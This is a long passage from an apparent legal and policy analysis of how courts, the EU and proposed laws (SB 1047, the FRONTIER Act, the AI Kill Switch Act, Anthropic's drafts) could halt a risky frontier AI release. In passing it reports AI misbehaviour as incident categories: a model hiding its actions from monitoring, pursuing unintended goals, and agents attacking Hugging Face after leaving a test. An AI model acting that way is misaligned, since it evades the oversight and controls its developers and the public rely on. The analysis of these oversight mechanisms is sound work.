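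That is a good line, but it overstates what the executives asked for. They called for rules or a slower pace across the industry, not a court order against one company.

The non-profit groups that sued the leading AI developers in November have a harder task, because the presumption in *IT Corp.* helps only public bodies. They may still be entitled to sue. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm from AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*, and California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss under the Unfair Competition Law in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

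### The free-speech argument

Lab B could also invoke the First Amendment, arguing that a model's code and answers are both expression, so an order against the release silences speech before it takes place. Lawyers call such an order a prior restraint, and American courts almost never allow one. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

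The claim that code is speech has some support. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician persuaded a federal appeals court that the source code of his encryption program was expression, and that requiring an export licence for it was a prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech, yet upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court applied a less strict test because the order targeted what the program did on a computer.

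Weights look more like the DVD program. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody learns much from reading a model's billions of weights. Lab B would also keep its weights on its own servers, so it would not be communicating them to anyone. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Models* (2024), Rozenshtein, who later analysed the Anthropic order, argued against a general constitutional right to distribute models.

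Scholars disagree more sharply about whether the Constitution protects a model's answers. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) argues that it generally does, largely because users have a right to read the answers and to use them in their own speech. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) replies that no person chose to communicate what a model outputs, and that developers often cannot predict it. Courts have not settled the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the widow of a man killed at Florida State University was arguing in another federal court that free speech does not shield OpenAI from her lawsuit.

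The argument about users seems right for at least some bans. A government that blocked a model because of its answers about elections would be controlling what people read, which is the kind of abuse the Cato Institute fears.

But an order can affect speech without being an unlawful restraint. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to treat an injunction keeping protesters away from a clinic as such a restraint, because the judge had issued it over their earlier conduct, not their message. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law affected speech and applied the milder test, which requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a measure that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

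Lab B's strongest reply would be that a biology filter is entirely about content, since its purpose is to keep certain information from users. In the closest precedent for the state, a federal judge in 1979 stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped that case after others published similar information, so no higher court approved the order.

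The Attorney General could make his case easier to defend by asking for less. The order would hold Lab B to a specific promise and end when the filter works, and users could read anything the older models produce in the meantime. Florida's request that OpenAI develop no model without outside approval would be much harder to defend, because it also covers harmless models. An order against training is not clearly easier to defend than one against release, even though nobody is reading the model's answers yet, because the Supreme Court said in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that the Constitution protects creating speech as much as distributing it.

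### Challenges to disclosure laws

The First Amendment could also undermine the duty to publish a safety framework. xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints part of the March ruling that denied xAI an injunction. The judge found that the summaries help customers choose between models, and so treated them as commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely.

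Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI on appeal could also endanger SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the appeal judges appeared sceptical of the company at the hearing on 18 November.

A climate ruling by the same appeals court that month is less reassuring. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations but temporarily blocked compulsory reports on climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A safety framework looks more like the risk reports, because it contains a company's judgements about what might go wrong. If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the Attorney General could no longer rely on the SB 53 violation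 to support his injunction, but he could still argue that Lab B's promise deceived its customers.

### Federal challenges to state law

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. A month later, the Justice Department created a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws (Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*, 2026). The task force may challenge a state law on the grounds that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal rules, or is otherwise illegal, according to the department's memo (CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*).

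The executive order does not itself override any state law. Congress can override state law, as it did for airline prices and largely did for car emissions, but a president cannot do so by announcing a policy. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force therefore has to win in court against each state law separately. No federal statute sets safety rules for frontier models, so a claim that federal law already overrides SB 53 has little legal basis.

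Interstate commerce is a more plausible ground for a challenge. The Supreme Court reads the Constitution as limiting how much one state may burden trade among the states. In April 2026, xAI, which has no offices in Colorado, sued over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination and complained that the law applied to models built entirely outside the state (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*).

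The argument that a state law is invalid merely because it changes business in other states has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and upheld the dismissal of the farmers' challenge. A challenger can still try to show that the burden on trade is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. In defending an order to stop, California could cite the prevention of a mass killing, which is a larger benefit than better conditions for pigs.

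The scope of an injunction may matter more than the law behind it. An order that stops Lab B only from serving Californians would be fairly safe from legal challenge, but someone in Texas could still use the model. If the judge forbade the release everywhere, Lab B would object that a California court was deciding what Texans may buy. The state could answer that the company decides in California whether to release the model, and that a virus made with the model's help would not stay in Texas. New York would have a weaker case for a nationwide order against a model built in California.

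As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to overturn SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit in Colorado, but its complaint alleged unlawful discrimination (National Law Review, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, 2026). That argument would not work against a law on catastrophic risk. Colorado had repealed its law by July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August the department supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on software that undresses people in photographs (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

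Congress, unlike the task force, could itself bar states from enforcing their AI laws. A draft bill that two House members released in June would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording probably covers SB 53 but might not cover the Unfair Competition Law, because that law applies to every business. The Democrats' victory in November may change the bill's prospects.

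### Review by the EU courts

If the Commission orders Lab B on Friday 17 September to keep the model off the EU market, the company must comply at once. It then has two months, plus a ten-day allowance for distance, to ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the order. It could challenge the doubtful legal basis of interim measures, the Commission's account of the facts, or the severity of the ban.

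Suing does not suspend the order, so Lab B would have to separately ask the court's president to suspend it. Lab B would need to show that its case is plausible, that it faces an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage, and that the balance of interests is in its favour. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable unless it threatens a company's survival, and a company that takes in $60 billion a year can survive a two-week delay. Lab B would do better to argue that a rival would permanently take its customers, but it would need evidence.

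In the main case, the court would ask whether the order was proportionate, meaning suitable for its purpose, no stricter than necessary, and not out of proportion to the benefit. Lab B could argue that a European ban does little to prevent an epidemic if the model is on sale in America. It could also offer to make the model refuse all biology questions until the filter works. The Commission would need to explain why that cruder safeguard was not enough.

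EU courts require less certainty about future harm than *Winter* does. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a drug company challenged a ban on an antibiotic used to fatten livestock. The Council, which represents the member states, feared that the antibiotic would breed bacteria resistant to human medicines, although its scientific advisers had found no immediate risk. The court upheld the ban, holding that authorities may act before science proves a danger if they rely on a proper scientific assessment and not on conjecture. Good tests of Lab B's filter might meet that standard even if an outbreak remained unlikely.

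Free speech is also less of an obstacle in Europe. In *RT France v. Council* (2022), the General Court upheld a temporary ban on broadcasts by a Russian state-funded channel, even though broadcasting is clearly a form of expression.

### How long the cases take

| Case | Stage | Time from the suit or motion |
|---|---|---|
| *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* | County wins a preliminary injunction | Six months |
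| *People v. Uber* | California wins a preliminary injunction | Three months |
| Florida's motion against OpenAI | No ruling yet on 12 November 2026 | More than six weeks |
| xAI's suit over AB 2013 | Judge refuses the company an injunction | Nine weeks |
| xAI's suit over AB 2013 | Appeal hearing | Almost eleven months |
| *RT France v. Council* | Court refuses to suspend the ban | Three weeks |
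| *RT France v. Council* | Final judgment | Twenty weeks |
| *Pfizer v. Council* | Final judgment | More than three and a half years |

None of the preliminary injunctions in the table would have come in time for a release five days away. California's Attorney General would need a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within a day or so to keep things as they are until a fuller hearing. If a California judge grants one without notice, the hearing must follow within 15 days, or 22 if there is good cause. An order made on 16 September could run until 8 October, which is long enough to repair the filter. The Attorney General should still notify Lab B, because the Supreme Court objects to orders that restrain speech without an attempt to hear the speaker.

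Lab B could try to gain time by moving the case to federal court, as OpenAI did in Florida. The state judge must then pause the case until a federal judge sends it back. In Florida, Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back because OpenAI had "clearly" failed to meet the requirements, Tom's Hardware reported. A restraining order that the state judge has already issued stays in force during the move, so the Attorney General has good reason to get one before the lab moves the case.

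He should also ask for the order before the launch. In California, an appeal does not automatically suspend an order that forbids something, such as a release. It usually does suspend an order that compels a company to change what it is already doing, and Lab B would argue that withdrawing a model from millions of users is such a change. Uber kept its existing system throughout its 2020 appeal because the courts put the injunction on hold. Voters then changed the law in its favour.

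In Europe, slow courts favour the Commission once it has made its order. If Lab B asked for a suspension on Monday 20 September and the court moved as quickly as it did for RT France, it would rule on 12 October. The court's president can suspend an order sooner, even before hearing the Commission, but Lab B's engineers should have repaired the filter by 4 October anyway.

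## Drafting a law that can stop a release beforehand

To delay Lab B by two weeks, California's Attorney General has to use a safety promise to establish a violation of a general business statute, then find a judge who will act within days. A legislator could instead draft a law that grants the power to delay a release. California's legislature tried this in 2024, and members of Congress and Anthropic drafted several more versions in 2026, but none of these proposals has become law.

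### The proposals and their status

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) in August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later because he thought it would give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI chatbot safety bills under threat as Newsom ponders restrictions* (2025). He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

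Two bipartisan bills followed in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act*, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a dangerous model. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. By late October they had not moved it forward, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

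In October, it emerged that Anthropic was circulating a federal bill of its own. The company had also written to Newsom on 15 October with a similar proposal for California.

The November elections have not made any of these texts likely to become law. Every bill that the current Congress has not passed lapses when it ends on 3 January 2027. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and neither House bill appears to have had a committee vote by early December. Democrats will have more influence in the new Congress, but most of them dislike that the FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws. Any bill also needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, according to Business Standard's *US senators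 weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

| Proposal | What an order could stop | What officials would have to show | Who would order the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Release, and most use inside the company | A violation, such as an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A state court, at the Attorney General's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Training, internal use and release | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary |
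| AI Kill Switch Act | A model already in operation | That a serious incident has occurred | The Homeland Security Secretary |
| Senate draft | Release | Still under negotiation | The federal government, with a challenge in court |
| Anthropic's federal draft | Release or deployment, perhaps more | A foreseeable and imminent danger | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Anthropic's letter to Newsom | Use by customers, internal use and further development | An imminent risk of catastrophic harm | A court, at the Attorney General's request |

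### Which decisions to cover

Before training a model, SB 1047 required a developer to write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a full shutdown, stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. After training, the bill banned the developer from releasing the model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The same ban covered using the model inside the company for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. New York's legislature copied much of this ban into the RAISE Act and later removed it.

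SB 1047 had no revenue threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, which very probably describes Lab A's. If Lab A's founder had used a dangerous model in his contract business, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop him.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend the training run itself. The emergency power would cover every frontier developer, including Lab A, whatever its revenue. But the Secretary might not find out that Lab A has a dangerous model. A developer would have to publish a safety framework only after spending at least $1 billion on AI development within three years and earning more than $50 million. Licensed outside evaluators would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

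An order can also cover only some uses of a model, or depend on a particular safeguard. The Secretary could forbid Lab B to release its model until the biology filter works, but let the engineers keep testing the model. An order would automatically apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so Lab B could not avoid the order by renaming a slightly altered version.

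The AI Kill Switch Act would not help with Lab B. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But under the bill's text, the Homeland Security Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident has occurred", and a missing filter is not an incident.

The list of incidents is fairly broad, though. It includes a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system, even if nobody is hurt, and a model pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Both must happen outside structured testing to count, so OpenAI might have argued that its agents' attack on Hugging Face did not qualify. The government could have answered that a test stops being structured when the agents leave it.

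An order to shut a model down also works only if the company can carry it out. CNA reported that Anthropic opposes requirements to build switches that turn off entire models. In the fuller account in Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026), Anthropic accepts that every frontier developer should be able to stop its models quickly, but it thinks a law that relies on this alone would offer false comfort. It would rather disable a single misbehaving agent or cut off one customer where that is enough. That would work against a hacker with an account, but not against a defect like Lab B's, which affects every account.

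### A permit, or a power to step in

None of these proposals appears to make a release depend on a government permit. An early version of SB 1047 came closest, requiring developers to decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out that a model would have hazardous capabilities. By April 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) had made this assessment optional. A developer that ruled out the danger could have skipped most of the bill's duties by certifying its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office. The office could not have refused permission to train, and the final bill did not include the office.

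That April version would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to use one to deploy a frontier model. Later drafters might want to revive this idea, because a cloud provider can see an enormous order for chips long before a state official hears of the model and, unlike the founder, has no reason to keep it secret. The requirement would be less useful against a company that owns its chips.

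The Senate draft would give developers a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophes. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test a model, according to Business Standard. A company could not satisfy this duty by promising very little, as it could with the duty to follow a safety framework. But CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have to block a release.

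### Who decides, how fast, and on what evidence

Suppose the FRONTIER Act were in force and Lab B's tester called the Commerce Department on 13 September. The Secretary could make a provisional order after a preliminary look at the evidence. He would normally have to give Lab B notice and a chance to fix the problem first, though the bill sets no minimum period. If he gave the company four days and made the order on 17 September, it could last until 1 November, and Lab B's engineers need only until 4 October.

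Lab B could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. He would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But he could appoint the hearing officer himself, so the department would be reviewing its own head's order.

The company could challenge the provisional order in court only by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary made the order final, it would last 90 days, and he could renew it by making a new finding. The company could then seek review of the final order, but only in the federal trial court in Washington and only for errors such as arbitrary reasoning. This is still a much fuller review than Anthropic could have expected of Lutnick's export letter in June.

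Once the filter worked, the Secretary would have to lift the order. He would have 14 days to answer Lab B's request, so if the lab finished its repairs on 4 October, it might have to wait until 18 October to launch.

Disobeying the order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. Lab B's new model earns $16 million a day, so the fine alone would not stop a determined management. The bill also sets prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations, and a court would have to enforce the order without considering whether the harm was irreparable. Fines under the AI Kill Switch Act could reach $20 million a day, which is more than the model earns.

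The AI Kill Switch Act has a shorter appeal process. A developer has 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. The developer may then go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

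Anthropic's federal draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge of the federal trial court in Washington before it could halt a model. Evaluators registered with the department would assess developers periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. If Lab B's evaluator recognised the danger on 13 September and took the full 72 hours to report it, Commerce would have four days to prepare its case and get a ruling.

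This proposal is stricter on developers than what Anthropic once favoured. In July 2024 the company asked California's legislature to limit enforcement of SB 1047 before harm occurs and to focus on companies that had caused actual catastrophes. The final bill still let the Attorney General seek an injunction in advance. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom in October, supporting shutdown controls and independent auditors, but it did not propose letting a government block a model, Infobae reported.

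### Whether a 5 percent risk is imminent

The hardest word to apply in these drafts is "imminent". Suppose evaluators estimate that Lab B's model, without the filter, has a 5% chance of enabling an outbreak that kills more than 50 people within a year.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could probably act. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an event, and an imminent one as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to be near, even if the deaths would come much later. A 5% risk is surely material. It would be present once customers could use the model, so it is impending on 13 September, a week before the launch.

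Lab B would object that this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, because any model with a material risk would qualify as soon as it was on sale, and Congress would be unlikely to call that an emergency. A judge might be sympathetic, but courts usually follow a statute's own definition of a word even when it differs from ordinary usage.

Anthropic's draft is less promising for the official. According to Business Today, it requires the model to pose a "foreseeable and imminent danger" of causing the damage. Unless the draft defines "imminent" more broadly, Lab B will say that it means "about to happen". A 5% chance of the damage over a year is roughly a one in a thousand chance in any single week, and the company would argue to the judge that such a danger is not imminent.

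On that reading, the danger may never become imminent. The weekly chance stays at about one in a thousand all year, so Commerce's case doesn't get stronger from one week to the next unless someone is found to be making a virus already. At that point, police action would be more useful than an order against Lab B.

The official has a respectable precedent for reading "imminent" more widely. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about oil-contaminated soil, the US Supreme Court said that a danger is imminent only if it threatens to occur immediately. But it also accepted that the effects may come later as long as the threat exists now, and the official would quote that passage. Lab B would quote the requirement of immediacy. It could add that the waste law in that case applies to anything that "may present" an imminent danger, which is easier to prove than that something does present one.

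A legislator can avoid a dispute over the word "imminent" by defining it. American pesticide law treats a hazard as imminent if continued use during the ordinary proceedings would probably pose an unreasonable risk, taking costs and benefits into account. Under a similar test for models, a judge would decide whether it is reasonable to leave the model on sale while the government finishes its case. For Lab B, the judge would weigh a one-in-500 chance of an outbreak against a two-week delay. If the outbreak might kill 100,000 people, the judge would have little difficulty choosing the delay.

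Another option is to write a number into the law, such as a 1% chance in a year. Developers would know the threshold in advance, and nobody would have to argue about the meaning of "imminent". But the evaluators' 5% is partly a judgement about how many people want to make a virus and how competent they are. A second team might estimate 0.5% or 20%, and the dispute would then be over which evaluator to use.

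The drafts also cover different dangers. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* lists three for Anthropic's draft: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model going beyond human control. A model that gave expert help with nerve gas would apparently fall outside that draft. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not information already publicly available in much the same form.

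### Whether to require prior approval

An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues for licensing frontier developers. The law normally deals with dangerous businesses through insurance, bonds and compensation funds. All of these rely on money to make up for the harm afterwards, and money can't make up for a catastrophe. The essay therefore calls for independent testing before release and a public authority that can pause training or deployment. It notes that when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, it required them to hold a federal licence.

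The argument is persuasive against relying on fines, but it does not by itself show that prior approval is better than a power to issue emergency orders, because an order that arrives in time prevents the same deaths. The case for approval depends on the weaknesses of emergency orders. Officials may hear of a release too late, and they have to prove the danger. Prior approval would require Lab B to apply to them before the release and supply the evidence about the model's safety.

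The usual objection is that nobody knows how to run the tests. A drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not, but an evaluator cannot give a model to would-be terrorists to see whether it helps them make viruses. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is wary of new regulation, asks who would set the criteria and doubts that government agencies could hire enough people who understand the models. If the tests are poor, an approval might be very weak evidence that a model is safe, and the public might trust it anyway.

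Poor tests are as much of a problem for emergency orders as for prior approval, because an official who can't tell whether a model is safe can't prove that it is dangerous either. In that case, prior approval keeps the model from being released, while the other designs allow its release. Weak tests therefore make it more important to decide whether it is worse to delay a safe model or release a dangerous one, but they are not really an argument against approval. For a model that might help to kill thousands of people, an unnecessary delay seems the smaller mistake. That is not true of every model that writes advertising copy, so a licence should cover only the few most capable models.

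A delay could still do harm. A model that speeds up medical research might have saved lives had it been released sooner, and Chinese developers would not have to wait. Common Dreams argues that rivals can solve such problems with enforceable agreements, as they did for nuclear weapons, and that training runs are easy enough to spot because they need advanced chips and huge data centres. That may be right, but no such agreement exists, and the two governments have so far set up only a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue. The objection is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks, and even Lorica considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

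Both sides cite nuclear power. In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives it as an example of reactive, restrictive regulation to avoid. Licensing made the industry safer, according to the essay in Common Dreams. Both claims can be true, so the example doesn't settle the disagreement.

A licence also gives officials more room for abuse. Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, describes how the administration tried to bar federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic after the company refused to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. (Raul signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the resulting lawsuit.) If the company's next model required a licence, such an administration could block it without a ban by never deciding on the application.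 Common Dreams concedes that a licence must not become a way to extract favours. A legislator could reduce the danger by treating an application as approved after a fixed period unless the agency refuses it with published reasons, but an unprepared agency would then approve dangerous models by default.

### Whether a judge should decide first

Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticises the secrecy of the June export order. That secrecy is the best argument for involving a judge. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had to show a judge its evidence about Fable before the model went offline. If the evidence was as weak as Anthropic said, the judge would have refused.

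A judge who is not an expert on viruses would have to choose between Lab B's scientists and the government's, possibly over a weekend. Judges manage this in cases about medicines and bridges, but a cautious judge who hears two plausible experts will tend to find that the government has not proved its case, and the model will go on sale.

A judge can't check an official who does nothing. Under both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, the federal government could halt a model over the dangers they cover only through the procedure they set out. If the Commerce Secretary were a friend of Lab B's chief executive, no other department could step in. The FRONTIER Act would at least leave states their general laws, so California's Attorney General could still sue Lab B for deceiving its customers. A legislator who worries about favouritism as well as persecution might let a second official, such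 as a state attorney general, bring the case to court.

The FRONTIER Act relies on publicity and expiry dates to restrain officials. The Secretary would have to send every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, explaining any redactions, and could not follow one provisional order with another unless the facts had materially changed. Even so, 45 days without judicial review is a long time in this industry, and an official who wanted to spoil a company's launch could do so once. A fairer version would keep the immediate order but let a judge review the evidence within a week or two.

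### Who writes the thresholds

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that 50 deaths or a billion dollars is a high bar, and that Anthropic wrote a bill that would apply to itself. In 2025, White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds could protect start-ups.

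The rule's procedure gives more reason to suspect self-interest than its numbers do, since SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same numbers. The rule requires an imminent danger and a judge's prior consent, and it forbids every other agency to act. These terms would have made the June shutdown much harder to impose on the company that drafted the rule. The rule could still be sound, since an executive who has lived through an arbitrary order may well know what is wrong with it. But legislators should ask someone outside the company to define "imminent".

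Drafters should also look at who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's federal draft would let developers pay them directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Lorica recalls that banks paid the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis. An evaluator that wants a lab's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. Anthropic's letter to Newsom describes a better arrangement, in which developers would pay into a state-run fund, and officials would grade the evaluators on their record and could assign them by lot or in rotation.

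### A waiting period

A legislator who finds a licence too burdensome and an emergency order too uncertain could borrow from merger law. Developers of the most capable models would have to notify the regulator 30 days before a release, hand over their test results, and wait. If nobody objected, the release could go ahead without a permit. If an official found a serious problem, she could issue a short-term order stopping the release and defend it before a judge.

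Lab B would have had to give notice by 21 August, and the file would have shown that the filter was missing. The official would not have needed the tester to risk his career, and she would have had a month instead of a week. If Lab B's notice had left out the missing filter, that would have been a false statement to a regulator before the release, which is much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe. An agency too busy to read the file would miss the problem, but the public would be no worse off than it is now.

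The same rule is harder to write for Lab A, which never plans to release anything. A law requiring notice before internal use would have to define when that use begins, which is difficult because developers' staff constantly try out unfinished models. The law could instead require notice before a training run above a certain size, since the founder has to decide how many chips to reserve. At that stage, though, the file would contain a budget and a schedule, and nobody could test the model yet.
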